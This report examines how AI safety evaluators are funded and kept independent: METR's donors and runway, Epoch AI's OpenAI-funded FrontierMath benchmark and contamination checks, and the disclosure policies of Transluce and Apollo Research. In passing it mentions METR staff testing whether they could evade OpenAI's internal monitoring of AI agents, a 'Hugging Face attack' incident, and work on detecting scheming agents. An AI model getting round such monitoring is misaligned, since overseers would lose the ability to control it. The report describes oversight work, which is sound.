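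Refusing developer payment does not give an evaluator the right to enter a company. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* (2026) describes a proposal by Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI to address this problem. As far as they knew, the only people to examine the Hugging Face incident had done so "at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent". They want a federal body with the power to compel documents and testimony, modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes in the United States. The new body could bring in outside evaluators such as METR, which would then no longer need the company's invitation, regardless of who paid their staff.

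### How a softened report might come to light

An earlier version of METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report raised 17 minor issues and 6 significant ones, while the published version raised 9 minor and 3 significant. On its face, the review appears to have become gentler as Anthropic responded to it.

METR says the numbers fell because Anthropic fixed many of the problems. If so, the review worked as it should. But the numbers would also fall if a reviewer dropped objections to please the company. Distinguishing the two would require matching each missing objection to a change in Anthropic's text, using earlier drafts of both documents. The totals are also imperfect because some issues in the final version were new.

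Another approach would be to compare METR's reports on companies that cooperate with its reports on companies that don't. If METR described similar faults more harshly in the second group, this would suggest that its relationships with companies influence its reports. But its assessments without company involvement cover openly available models from DeepSeek and Qwen, and METR couldn't see those companies' internal systems, so any difference in tone might only reflect what it was able to examine.

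One of the three investigators who worked at OpenAI wrote a personal post on Planned Obsolescence, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, which called the incident "absolutely wild" and a major warning shot that might be the last. The official report is much drier, but this contrast proves little, since organisations usually write more cautiously than their staff do. The post does show that METR did not stop an investigator from expressing alarm in public.

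A METR employee who thought a report was too soft would have trouble proving it, because METR's confidentiality policy limits staff to public information when they comment on developers. Companies would share much less without such a rule, but it also keeps the people who know most about how a draft changed from freely discussing the evidence behind it.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI cut METR off after unwelcome findings. METR published an evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026 and was testing OpenAI's monitoring again in October. This is only modestly reassuring, because an evaluator that had already softened its reports to keep its access would also be invited back.

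The footnote on the OpenAI investigation is the only direct evidence that concern about access influenced any of these reports, and it shows that the concern affected judgement calls about how to present the findings. No public evidence shows that METR changed a conclusion to please a developer. METR could make its assurance easier to check by asking an outsider, under the same confidentiality agreement, to compare the first and final drafts and publish a short opinion on whether any criticism was removed without good reason.

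## METR's donors, income and staff

METR's researchers can criticise a developer without losing their salaries because donors pay them. Their job security depends on how much donors give, how many donors there are and how fast METR spends. The large sums METR has announced since 2024 are mostly pledges that donors may take years to pay, so comparing them with a single year's spending can mislead.

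### Promises, income and spending

METR announced its first large grant in *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). The Audacious Project, a funding initiative based at the nonprofit TED, had raised about $38 million for Canary, a joint project of METR and the research institute RAND. About $17 million of this was for METR. The Audacious Project's *Canary* (2024) describes a plan running to 2027, by which time the partners hoped that any new AI system could undergo rigorous safety tests before its release.

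METR's 2024 tax return, summarised in ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*, is the best public record of its actual income. METR reported $13.6 million in contributions, which made up 99.7% of its revenue, and the rest was investment income. It reported no revenue from services, which supports its statement that developers pay it no fees, at least for that year. The return can't rule out a grant from a developer, which would have counted as a contribution. METR spent $8.2 million, about half of it on salaries.

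The contributions in a tax return may include money not yet received, because American nonprofits of METR's size usually record an unconditional promise in the year the donor makes it. METR can't have recorded its whole $17 million share of the Audacious money in 2024, because it reported less than that in total contributions that year.

| Period | Amount | What the figure measures | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
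| October 2024 | About $17 million | Commitment for a plan running to 2027 | METR |
| 2024 | $13.6 million | Contributions recorded | ProPublica |
| 2024 | $8.2 million | Spending | ProPublica |
| End of 2024 | $5.4 million | Net assets (what METR owned minus what it owed) | ProPublica |
| Six months to August 2026 | About $71 million | Commitments | METR |

The 2024 contributions probably include part of the Audacious commitment, so adding these figures together would count that money twice. METR's income may also have grown much less than the fivefold increase suggested by CNBC (2026), which described the $71 million as "up from" the $13.6 million of 2024. The $13.6 million covers one year, whereas donors could spread the $71 million over several.

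### Who gives the money

METR names 17 donors or groups of donors on its website. It also has a contract with the European AI Office, which is a client rather than a donor.

| Type | Donors METR names |
|---|---|
| Funding collective | The Audacious Project |
| Foundations | Sijbrandij Foundation, The Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, Packard Foundation, LaCentra-Sumerlin Foundation, Astralis Foundation, Expa.org |
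| Pooled funds | Longview Philanthropy, Effektiv Spenden |
| Donors who follow a fund's recommendations | Survival and Flourishing Fund |
| Individuals | People from the trading firm Jane Street, David Farhi, Geoff Ralston, Dylan Field, Steve Newman |
| Government | UK AI Security Institute |

METR tells potential donors that it relies on "a wide range of independent donors". Its donor list supports "wide range" but gives no amounts, so a few donors could still provide most of the funding. Longview's pooled fund lists a $220,000 grant to METR in 2023, some of which may have come from Longview's partners. METR's share of the Audacious money was about 77 times that amount.

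The Audacious Project is a group of donors. Its members include the Gates Foundation, the Skoll Foundation, Emerson Collective and the philanthropist MacKenzie Scott, but METR didn't say in its announcement which of them paid for Canary. If several did, one could leave without METR losing the whole $17 million. But the initiative chooses a new group of projects every year, so METR can't assume it will get a second grant when the first runs out.

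Donors can also limit what METR does with their money. The Audacious grant was for developing and running tests of how well AI systems can act on their own. METR was already working on this, so the condition probably didn't restrict it much. Gifts through every.org have no conditions, so METR could spend them on something its larger donors don't care about.

### How much comes from the largest donors

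American charities have to report a figure that gives some idea of how much they depend on large donors. On Schedule A of the tax return, a charity adds up as many as five years of support, takes 2% of the total as a threshold, and reports how much its donors gave above that threshold. If METR's total were the $13.6 million it received in 2024, the threshold would be about $273,000, and a donor who gave $5 million would add about $4.7 million to the reported figure.

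This calculation leaves out gifts from governments and from other publicly supported charities, so it can badly understate METR's dependence on a few donors. A $5 million gift made directly by one person would count towards the excess, but the excess would normally be zero if that person gave the money through a donor-advised fund.

Impala's *MODEL EVALUATION AND THREAT RESEARCH INC*, a page on a site that collects data about nonprofits, lists three grants to METR in 2024, from the Alignment Research Center, Founders Pledge and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. The last two pass on other people's money, so their names don't reveal the original donors.

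The largest of the three grants was slightly more than $4.5 million, about a third of METR's contributions for the year. Impala doesn't name the donor. The Alignment Research Center is a plausible candidate, because METR had just separated from it. METR's net assets at the end of 2024 exactly equalled its surplus for the year, so it began the year with no net assets. Its former parent may have transferred money that donors had already given for the evaluation team, in which case the grant would be very little evidence of METR's dependence on any current donor.

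Impala lists a median of $184,000 for the three grants, so they can't have totaled much more than $5 million. That leaves more than $8 million of METR's 2024 contributions without a publicly known donor. According to an AI-written summary on Impala, no single source provided half or more of METR's revenue. The summary fits the other figures but is weak evidence.

Charities report their large donors to the tax authority on another form, Schedule B, but the public copy omits the names. Tax returns are also slow to appear. In October 2026, METR's most recent return was for 2024, according to CNBC, so the public returns don't yet cover the $71 million.

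One grant supplied about a third of METR's recorded contributions in 2024, and the people behind most of the money are not publicly known. METR could show how much it relies on its largest donors, without naming anyone, by publishing the share of its income that comes from the largest donor and from the five largest.

### How long the money would last

A nonprofit's runway is how long it could operate on the money it has. At METR's 2024 spending of about $686,000 a month, $71 million would last 103 months, or just over eight and a half years. But METR has grown since then and wants to grow much more. The table shows how higher spending would shorten the runway, ignoring any money METR already had. The last two rows use a hypothetical cost of $600,000 per employee, which would be right if salaries averaged $300,000 and remained half of METR's spending.

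| Yearly spending | Basis | Months that $71 million covers |
|---|---|---|
| $8.2 million | METR's spending in 2024 | 103 |
| $15 million | METR's estimate of what its three main lines of research could use in 2026 | 57 |
| $30 million | 50 employees at $600,000 each | 28 |
| $60 million | 100 employees at $600,000 each | 14 |

METR's runway is probably closer to a little over two years than to eight. If it succeeds in hiring, it will have to start raising money again sooner.

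These figures also assume that METR can spend the money whenever it needs to. If the donors paid in four equal yearly instalments, METR would receive $17.75 million in the first year. If it spent $30 million that year, it would need about $12 million from elsewhere, even though the total pledged would cover more than two years of spending at that rate.

Free tokens keep METR's spending down as well. A year at the unusually high rate of the OpenAI investigation would cost about $24 million.

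METR could have covered its 2024 spending without the largest grant that Impala traced. Its revenue would have fallen to $9.1 million, still $0.9 million more than it spent, but it would have had almost nothing in reserve for 2025.

The Audacious Project is the largest donor whose contribution METR has announced. Its $17 million comes to about $5.7 million a year if spread evenly over three years. That was more than two-thirds of METR's 2024 spending, so if METR had lost the money then, it would have had to find another donor quickly or make severe cuts. The same amount would be less than a fifth of a $30 million budget.

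The same calculation for the $71 million requires a guess about how much the largest donor promised. If it was a third, as with the largest grant in 2024, and that donor withdrew, METR would have about $47 million left. At $30 million a year, that would last 19 months instead of 28. METR would have to stop hiring, but it would have time to look for another donor. So a single donor probably couldn't close METR quickly by withdrawing, unless that donor had promised far more than a third or the other donors left too.

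### Hiring against AI companies

METR had about 20 staff in early 2024. In April 2026, the Indian Express profile *How do you measure an AI boom?* described it as a 30-person nonprofit. By the summer it had about 35 employees, and in October CNBC reported that it had fewer than 50 full-time staff. In November, METR's website listed 27 technical and six operations staff, along with its leaders and policy staff. The largest developers employ thousands of people.

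In METR's 2025 appeal for donations, Barnes called growing the team "the central constraint" on publishing more and better research, and said a lack of money was partly to blame. In early 2026, METR told its supporters that it was "investing heavily in hiring". METR said in its next report that it had recruited researchers from top PhD programmes, an experienced chief operating officer and the founder of another nonprofit, and had given full-time jobs to some of its best contractors. It credited this hiring to its donors and to strong interest from candidates.

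By August, Barnes no longer thought money was the main problem. She told Business Insider, as reported by Business Standard, that METR was struggling to find enough researchers despite raising substantial funding. According to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese account of the same interview, she would ideally make the team many times larger and could raise the money for it, but there weren't enough suitable people. Governments, companies and even religious groups had asked METR for help, and it couldn't cover all the work.

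Barnes has some reason to emphasise a shortage of researchers, since publicity may bring in applicants. But as the head of a charity, she has a stronger reason to tell donors that she needs more money, and she said the opposite, which makes her statement more believable.

In the summer of 2026, METR advertised jobs paying up to $503,000 a year, and it describes its base salaries as "competitive with top AI labs". Actual pay can be well below the top of an advertised range, though. In 2024, METR advertised a job at $209,000 to $555,000, but the highest total pay listed on its tax return for that year was about $274,000, including money from related organisations. Some of the people listed may have worked for only part of the year.

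Base salary excludes shares, which AI companies can also give their staff and which may be worth more than the salary. A nonprofit has no shares to give. If METR and a developer both offered an engineer a salary of $400,000, but the developer added shares worth $600,000 a year, METR would have to pay $1 million a year in cash to match the offer. Doing this for 20 engineers would add $12 million a year to a $30 million budget and shorten METR's runway from 28 months to 20.

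METR's shortage of talent is partly a shortage of money. It could probably hire more people if it paid enough, but it would spend its donations much faster and might have to raise the pay of its existing staff too. Barnes's statement is best understood to mean that METR can't find enough good researchers at the salaries it is willing to pay.

A start-up that sells its work can offer its own shares. CNBC reports that Vals AI, a for-profit evaluator that tests models on industry-specific tasks, grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and raised $40 million. Vals AI does different work from METR, so the comparison is loose, but its growth shows that a small evaluator can expand quickly in this market.

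METR's independence also makes recruiting harder. If a recruit still owns shares in a developer and METR has to keep them off work involving that company, they are less useful to METR than to a rival employer that doesn't care about the conflict.

Hiring from other nonprofits has a different drawback. METR's technical staff now includes Ryan Greenblatt, who was at Redwood Research when he helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. If he has changed employer, METR has gained an experienced investigator without increasing the number in the field. Recruiting new PhDs does increase that number, though they take longer to become useful.

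### Money, people or access

METR's three main constraints are money, skilled staff and access to companies, and money is now the least limiting. One METR employee and one Redwood employee spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring. Even at the highest salary METR advertised in 2026, three weeks of its employee's time would cost about $29,000. Preparation and review would add to this, but METR could afford hundreds of such tests. It has published two, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI. To do more, it needs people skilled enough to evade a monitoring system and companies willing to have their systems tested.

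If Google and Meta offered METR the same access that Anthropic does, METR would struggle to use it. Between 22 September and 5 November 2026, it published a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model, two reviews of Anthropic's risk report and the test of OpenAI's monitoring. Barnes had said in the summer that there was more work than METR could handle.

Twenty more good researchers, however, would have plenty to do even if developers offered no more access. Early in 2026, METR reported that its expanded set of time-horizon tasks was "nearly saturated", meaning that the best models could do almost all of them. The original tasks had mostly taken human contractors eight hours or less, and METR now needs much longer ones. Its trial of how much AI speeds up programmers had also run into trouble, partly because some programmers declined to take part or withheld the work they expected AI to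 speed up most. METR can work on both problems using models already on sale.

Talent therefore limits METR's work more than anything else. This could change if developers withdrew the access they now give, or if METR became several times larger, because its new staff would need more invitations from developers.

Access already limits what METR can tell the public about a particular company more than staff size does. Anthropic invited METR to study how fast its research was accelerating, and provided about 11 weeks of internal data and interviews with employees. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers disagreed on some points, and a larger team might have resolved a few of them.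 But Anthropic's redactions also stopped METR from publishing more detailed estimates of the acceleration, and hiring more staff would not have changed that.

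## Epoch AI and the maths benchmark OpenAI paid for

Epoch AI is a nonprofit that researches the progress of AI. Like METR, it relies mainly on donations, but it also takes paid work from developers whose models it scores. In 2024, OpenAI paid it to create FrontierMath, a test of very hard maths problems. OpenAI owned the problems and could see most of the answers, and the public learned of its involvement only on the day OpenAI announced a record score. Refusing the money would have prevented nearly all of this, and a better contract would have prevented most of it, but without OpenAI's money Epoch might not have built the test.

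### What OpenAI bought

FrontierMath is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for comparing models. Mathematicians wrote its problems for the benchmark and kept them unpublished so that the answers couldn't have appeared in a model's training data. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours and the hardest take days, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. The original 300 problems make up Tiers 1 to 3, and Epoch later added 50 harder ones as Tier 4. For each problem, the model submits a short program that returns its answer, and it gets one point if the answer is right and none otherwise.

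OpenAI commissioned the original 300 FrontierMath problems. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* states that OpenAI owns them and has the problems and solutions, except for a holdout set of about 50 whose solutions Epoch keeps to itself. Epoch may test any company's model on the problems and publish the results. But it needs OpenAI's written permission to share them with anyone else, so it couldn't have given Google the same access on its own.

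OpenAI then commissioned a harder set of problems, called Tier 4. Epoch withheld from OpenAI both the problems and the solutions for 20 of the 48 it hadn't made public. This protects the benchmark better than the first holdout did, because OpenAI has the questions in that one and could hire mathematicians to answer them.

### From the launch to the apology

Epoch launched FrontierMath in November 2024 without naming OpenAI. Its contract required OpenAI's permission to name the company. Epoch asked before the launch but received permission only shortly before 20 December, when OpenAI unveiled its o3 model. No earlier model had solved more than 2% of the problems, and OpenAI reported 25.2% for o3, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. On the same day, Epoch added a sentence to its paper thanking OpenAI for its "support in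 creating the benchmark", but did not disclose there that OpenAI had paid for the problems, owned them or had the answers.

In January 2025, a post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, complained on behalf of the contractors. Epoch had asked the more than 60 mathematicians who contributed to sign non-disclosure agreements and not to email about the problems or write them up in online editors. The post claimed that most of them had assumed only Epoch would see their work.

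Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised in the comments. He wrote that the contract had barred Epoch from disclosing who paid and what OpenAI could see, and that Epoch should have made openness with the mathematicians a condition of the deal. Epoch later admitted in a clarification that the contract had allowed it to tell contributors an AI company was sponsoring the work, and that it had told only some of them. The contract explains why the mathematicians didn't hear OpenAI's name, but Epoch alone was responsible for not telling some of them that an AI company was involved.

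The press took up the story within days. *'Manipulative and disgraceful': OpenAI's critics seize on math benchmarking scandal* (Meyer, 2025) quoted the AI critic Gary Marcus, who accused OpenAI of staging its presentation of o3 to make the model look closer to human-level AI than it was. The economist Paul Romer wrote in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech* that OpenAI had "secretly paid" for the benchmark and got privileged access in return.

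Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they agreed to take part, and to publish the same information without being asked. It also contacted the mathematicians individually. Its FrontierMath pages now carry a notice that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it.

### Payment, access and secrecy

Critics made three complaints, though they often treated the affair as a single scandal. OpenAI had paid the organisation that would score its models, it had seen problems that its rivals hadn't, and almost nobody knew. One LessWrong commenter objected only to the concealment, not to the payment or the access.

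There is little sign that OpenAI's payment made Epoch lenient. Epoch tested o3 itself in April 2025 and published a lower score than OpenAI's. In *OpenAI's o3*, Crouse (2025) reported the discrepancy as a gap in OpenAI's claims. Epoch suggested innocent explanations. OpenAI might have used more computing power or better supporting software, and it had tested o3 on an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch used 290.

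xAI, the developer of the Grok models, also paid Epoch, for an evaluation of Grok 4, and provided compute credits. Epoch signed no non-disclosure agreement and published a score of 2% on Tier 4, after technical errors had interrupted eight of the 48 problems and probably cost Grok those points. A paying developer can hardly have enjoyed that result. But a maths answer is right or wrong, so Epoch had far less room for leniency than METR has when it judges whether a developer's safety argument is convincing.

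The complaint about access is more serious. OpenAI could have used the problems in two ways.

- It could have trained a model on the problems and solutions, so that the model partly remembered the answers.
- It could have used them as a private yardstick, scoring many experimental models and keeping whichever changes raised the score.

Besiroglu said that OpenAI had promised not to train on the material, but the agreement was only verbal. It also didn't stop OpenAI from using the material to measure its models during development, which some LessWrong commenters thought was more valuable than training on it. Nat McAleese of OpenAI later wrote that the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o3 "at all". Outsiders can't check either assurance directly. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed the o3 score was legitimate but said that Epoch couldn't vouch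 for it until it had tested the model on a holdout set. He said that set was still in development, although Besiroglu had written as if it already existed.

Epoch has since made the comparison for newer models. A model that had memorised solutions should do worse on problems whose solutions OpenAI has never had. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives the figures for GPT-5.4 Pro.

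| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Private problems | 290 | 48 |
| Problems OpenAI has | 290 | 28 |
| Solutions OpenAI has | 237 | 28 |
| Score where OpenAI has the solution | 52% | 25% |
| Score where it does not | 42% | 55% |

The gap in Tiers 1–3 is in the direction that would suggest OpenAI's model benefited from OpenAI having seen the problems, while the gap in Tier 4 is in the opposite direction. Epoch found neither gap statistically significant. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5 Pro, had solved eight Tier 4 problems, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4: Battle Royale* reports that five of them were among the 20 that OpenAI had never seen.

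These results make wholesale memorisation very unlikely, but they can't exclude a modest advantage. With only 53 solutions held back in Tiers 1–3, a gap of less than roughly 15 percentage points could plausibly be due to chance. The comparison would also miss most of the benefit of exclusive access to the problems. A developer that used them to find better training methods would produce a model that was better at maths in general, including on the held-out problems. The model's score would be accurate, but the developer would have had help that its rivals were denied.

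The secrecy did harm even if OpenAI never misused the problems. For six weeks, readers thought no developer had seen FrontierMath, and for another month they had no official account of what OpenAI could see. The mathematicians lost the chance to decline to contribute, which some would have done, either because they didn't want to help a developer improve its models or because they had accepted lower pay believing they were working for a charity.

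### What refusing the money would have cured

If Epoch had followed METR's rule, it would have turned down the commission. OpenAI would then have had no claim to own the problems and no contractual right to the solutions, and there would have been no sponsorship to keep secret. So refusing would have removed the payment and, in this case, most of the other two faults.

It would not have kept the questions entirely private. Epoch has to send each problem to the model it is testing, and the most capable models mostly run on their developers' servers. A developer could in principle find the questions in its records, though not the solutions. Epoch tested one model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek through another company's servers for data security.

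Refusing payment also doesn't guarantee openness. METR took no fee for its Frontier Risk Report but let companies withdraw silently. Evaluators agree to secrecy in return for something they need, which may be money or access.

Epoch could instead have taken the money on terms that let it keep ownership of the problems, offer every developer the same access and name its sponsor from the start. It later came close to this with *FrontierMath: Open Problems* (2026), which introduced a benchmark of problems that mathematicians have tried and failed to solve. Epoch sells access to the programs that check proposed solutions, and it has committed to offering that access on uniform terms, with no exclusive deals. OpenAI is a customer, so developer money still helps fund the benchmark.

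OpenAI might not have accepted such terms in 2024, since exclusive access may have been much of what it was paying for. Besiroglu thought Epoch should have pushed harder, which suggests he saw some room to negotiate, at least over disclosure.

### Did donors leave a gap?

The technology investor Nat Friedman had paid for a pilot, and Epoch says it approached "several potential funders" before it partnered with OpenAI. So it is plausible that OpenAI paid for the full benchmark because philanthropists would not, but Epoch doesn't name the other funders or explain why they didn't pay for it.

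Epoch AI either had no donor willing to pay for FrontierMath or did not put the project ahead of other work. A general shortage of donations is not a convincing explanation for why it took OpenAI's money. Epoch's *Funders*, a page that lists donations of $70,000 or more, shows that Coefficient Giving, a large grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, had given Epoch about $13.2 million by April 2024. One LessWrong commenter used Epoch's job advertisements to make a rough estimate that FrontierMath cost between $400,000 and $2 million, which is only 3% to 15% of that sum. Epoch presumably needed most of the donated money for its staff and existing research.

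Several LessWrong commenters argued that a very hard, high-quality benchmark helps developers improve their models faster. Donors worried about rapid AI progress might have declined to fund Epoch's benchmark for that reason, but there is no evidence that any did.

Donors later paid for related work. Coefficient Giving provided $70,000 for improvements to FrontierMath in March 2025, two months after the dispute, and Schmidt Sciences funded the pilot of the open-problems benchmark. Epoch's funding gap in 2024 was therefore real but probably quite narrow, and a donor could have closed it with a small fraction of what Epoch has received since.

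| Source | Entries on Epoch's list | Total stated |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 9 grants, 2022–2026 | $47.8 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 2 grants | $0.6 million |
| Five individuals | 5 donations | $1.4 million |
| Sentinel Bio | 2 grants | $0.2 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | 1 grant | Not stated |
| OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic | 8 projects | Not stated |

Coefficient Giving supplied about 96% of the donations to Epoch with stated amounts. Almost half of what it has given Epoch came in one grant of $22.7 million, dated October 2026. The developers' projects include FrontierMath, model evaluations and a joint report, but their amounts are missing, so outsiders cannot calculate the developers' share of Epoch's income. For Coefficient Giving's share to fall below half, Epoch's other income would have to exceed $45 million, which is implausible for eight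 projects and a few consultancies, so Epoch could survive losing OpenAI's business far more easily than losing its main donor.

Paid work gives Epoch income to fall back on if that donor leaves, which METR has given up. It also addresses the complaint that donors subsidise rich companies, because Epoch aims to charge at least what industry consultants do. But the list shows exactly how much Epoch depends on a foundation with no model to sell and omits how much it earns from the companies whose models it scores, which is what readers most need to know after a dispute about undisclosed developer money.

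Epoch also invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI shares, so it stands to gain when AI companies do well, no matter who pays for its research.

### FrontierMath in 2026

In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. In June, it corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338, according to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. The errors had nothing to do with OpenAI's sponsorship, but they offer another way to check for memorisation. A model that had learned OpenAI's copy of the solutions would tend to reproduce the wrong answers in that copy, which a model solving the problems itself would rarely reach.

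OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of the corrected set, but Tier 4 is now of little use for ranking the best models. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* reports that the company's newest model scored 98%.

Epoch's latest set has no answer key to leak. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom selected 68 public problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still unsolved in August 2026. A computer program checks each proof. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of the problems and the other four models solved none.

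## Transluce and Apollo Research: different limits on developer money

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab in San Francisco, publishes the share of its revenue that comes from AI developers and their staff, a figure missing from Epoch's list. In 2025 it was 38%, all in gifts from employees of OpenAI and Anthropic. Apollo Research instead asks the organisations it works for to pay a market rate. Both groups limit developer money rather than refuse it. Limits and disclosure work well enough for small gifts from many people, but they can't remove the pressure on an evaluator that earns much of its income from the company it is testing.

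### What Transluce accepts

Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy*, last updated on 3 November 2026, allows the lab to take money from AI developers and their employees, including payment for evaluations. The policy lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI as examples of developers. It also covers closely affiliated bodies such as the OpenAI Foundation, so a company can't avoid the rules by giving through its charity.

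Transluce refuses any money that gives a funder editorial control or puts an area of research off limits. As an organisation, it also refuses to hold shares in AI developers or any other asset tied directly to their value. Epoch's investments in AI shares might break that rule.

For most other developer money, Transluce relies on disclosure.

- Every year, it publishes the share of its revenue that came from developers and their employees.
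- It labels any evaluation that was paid for and requires the developer to do the same.
- When it publishes findings about a particular system, it discloses any funding from the system's developer, that developer's immediate competitors or the employees of either.
- It discloses free compute credits and similar support in the research that used them.

The labelling rule also applies when a developer uses a paid evaluation to satisfy a regulator or its own internal rules. This could soon matter more, because executives of six AI companies pledged in late September 2026 to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). A developer might meet that pledge with an evaluation it paid for and call the evaluator independent. If the evaluator were Transluce, the developer would also have to disclose the payment.

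Transluce's employees, board members and contractors must report potential conflicts of interest if they carry out or oversee an evaluation meant to support public trust in a system. At a minimum, nobody may evaluate a developer's systems if they work for that developer or have a significant financial interest in it. A spouse's or dependent's shares count too.

The policy doesn't define "significant", and the minimum covers only the developer in which the person has a stake, so someone with a large holding in Anthropic could test a rival's model. Transluce can go beyond the minimum by recusing that person or having someone else check their work. The policy also has no waiting period for people who change jobs, so an engineer could leave OpenAI, sell her shares and begin testing its models at Transluce the following week. Brundage and colleagues recommend a waiting period for moves in both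 directions between AI companies and auditors.

### What METR's rule would do to the 38%

In 2025, 6% of Transluce's revenue came from the personal holdings of OpenAI employees and 32% from those of Anthropic employees. All of these donations were unrestricted, so the donors couldn't tie them to a particular project. Transluce received nothing from the companies themselves, and by November 2026 it had carried out no paid evaluations.

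METR's ban on employee gifts would exclude the whole 38%, though its earlier rule would probably have allowed these gifts. If Transluce had revenue of $10 million, it would lose $3.8 million under the ban, and its other funders would have to give 61% more to replace it. METR can afford to turn such money away after its recent fundraising, but a smaller evaluator might have to lay off a third of its staff.

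In exchange, METR avoids depending on people with a stake in the companies it assesses. Transluce accepts that risk. The risk is less direct than with a fee, because Anthropic can't stop its employees from giving. But many of these donors probably hold much of their wealth in Anthropic shares, so if the company's value fell sharply, Transluce could lose a large part of its income even if no one meant to punish it.

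Transluce doesn't disclose how many donors gave the 32%, and the number matters a great deal. If 200 engineers gave it, losing any one of them would barely affect Transluce, but a single donor would supply more than twice the share that auditing rules often tolerate from one client.

Anthropic's employees also gave more than five times as much as OpenAI's. If Transluce published a harsh report on OpenAI and a mild one on Anthropic, some readers would suspect a connection to the donations, a suspicion METR would not face. Those readers couldn't tell from the percentages whether they were right.

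The 38% is also a minimum estimate of how much Transluce relies on people with a stake in AI developers. Like METR's ban, the figure covers only people who worked for a developer when they gave, so it leaves out outside investors and former employees who kept their shares. It also excludes free credits, because Transluce defines funding as money.

Even so, Transluce is more open than METR about how much it gets from the people most likely to have a conflict. METR has the stricter rule about who may give, but it doesn't publish what each donor gives, so readers know less about its reliance on its largest donors.

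### Apollo's fees and investors

Apollo Research set out its norms in November 2025. It generally asks the organisations it works for to pay fair market value, at least until the field is mature enough for other arrangements to look promising. It refuses payment that depends on the outcome and work that would misrepresent its research. It recuses anyone with a financial interest in the company under evaluation.

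Outside its evaluation contracts, Apollo also refuses grants and investments from companies it evaluates or expects to evaluate. This limit is useful. If a developer paid a market price of $300,000 for an evaluation and also gave the evaluator a $3 million grant for general research, it could withhold a much larger sum after a bad report, and outsiders would find it harder to judge what the grant was for. Apollo's approach is nearly the reverse of Transluce's record so far, since Transluce has relied partly on gifts from developers' staff and has charged no fees for evaluations.

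Apollo used to look more like a conventional charity, still needing donations while it worked with the largest AI companies. Apollo Research's *18 Month Update* (2024) reported partnerships with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with Amazon and Microsoft to follow. At the time, Apollo was looking for philanthropists to make recurring seven-figure donations, and its leaders were spending much of their time on fundraising.

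In January 2026, Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was leaving its fiscal sponsor, the nonprofit that had housed it, to become a public benefit corporation. This is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Apollo argued that a nonprofit would struggle to meet the growing demand for its evaluations. It raised money from investors led by the firm 50Y, mainly to build products, and said that philanthropy would continue to support its governance and some of its research.

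Apollo's income can therefore come from clients, investors and philanthropists. Its norms strongly suggest that developers pay for evaluations, but it doesn't publish which developers have paid or how much, so an outsider can't tell whether they supply 10% of its income or 80%. An annual disclosure like Transluce's would show this.

The new products could create a bigger conflict than the evaluations do. Apollo is building software to monitor AI coding agents and is giving priority to companies at the frontier of developing or using agents, so its customers could include developers whose models it tests. The norms' ban on grants and investments from those developers does not cover software sales. A developer that disliked a report could cancel a software contract worth many times the evaluation fee. Koivula and Tlaie cite Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed over its work for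 Enron, as a warning about assessors that depend financially on the companies they assess.

Apollo won't take investment from companies it evaluates, but its published norms don't prohibit investment from those companies' shareholders, who can also have conflicts of interest.

Apollo has created "mission seats" on its board to protect its purpose. The directors who hold them must be independent of the company and its funders, and they may put the mission ahead of other considerations. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, holds the first seat. Mission directors have one seat out of three, and will have two out of six if the board grows to that size. Apollo's announcement doesn't mention a veto, and without one the other directors can outvote them.

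Apollo may also have received developers' money indirectly. Longterm Wiki lists it as a grantee of a safety fund connected to the developers' Frontier Model Forum, for a project on detecting scheming by AI agents. If the listing is correct, the grant wouldn't necessarily break Apollo's norms, because it was awarded by a fund rather than by a company that Apollo evaluates.

| Source of support | METR | Transluce | Apollo Research |
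|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's fee for an evaluation | Refuses | Allows, with a label | Generally asks for one |
| Developer's grant | Reports that it has accepted none | Allows, and would count it in its published share | Refuses if it evaluates the developer |
| Gift from a developer's employee | Refuses | Allows, and counts it in its published share | Published norms don't cover it |
| Free credits | Accepts | Accepts, and discloses them in the research | Published norms don't cover them |

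### The AEF-1 standard

Evaluators have tried to agree on some common rules. Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum*, an invitation to the launch of a network of evaluation organisations, lists speakers from METR, the research institutes RAND and AVERI, and SecureBio, which works on biological risks. The Forum's first standard, AEF-1, whose first version dates from late 2025, sets minimum conditions for independent third-party evaluations.

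Most of AEF-1 concerns whether evaluators can do the work properly. As Adan and colleagues describe it, evaluators must at least be able to put open-ended queries to the model, and ideally have access to its internal workings. They also need enough time and computing power to explore and refine their tests. They must control the scope and methods of the evaluation and how the results are presented, and be open about how they did the work.

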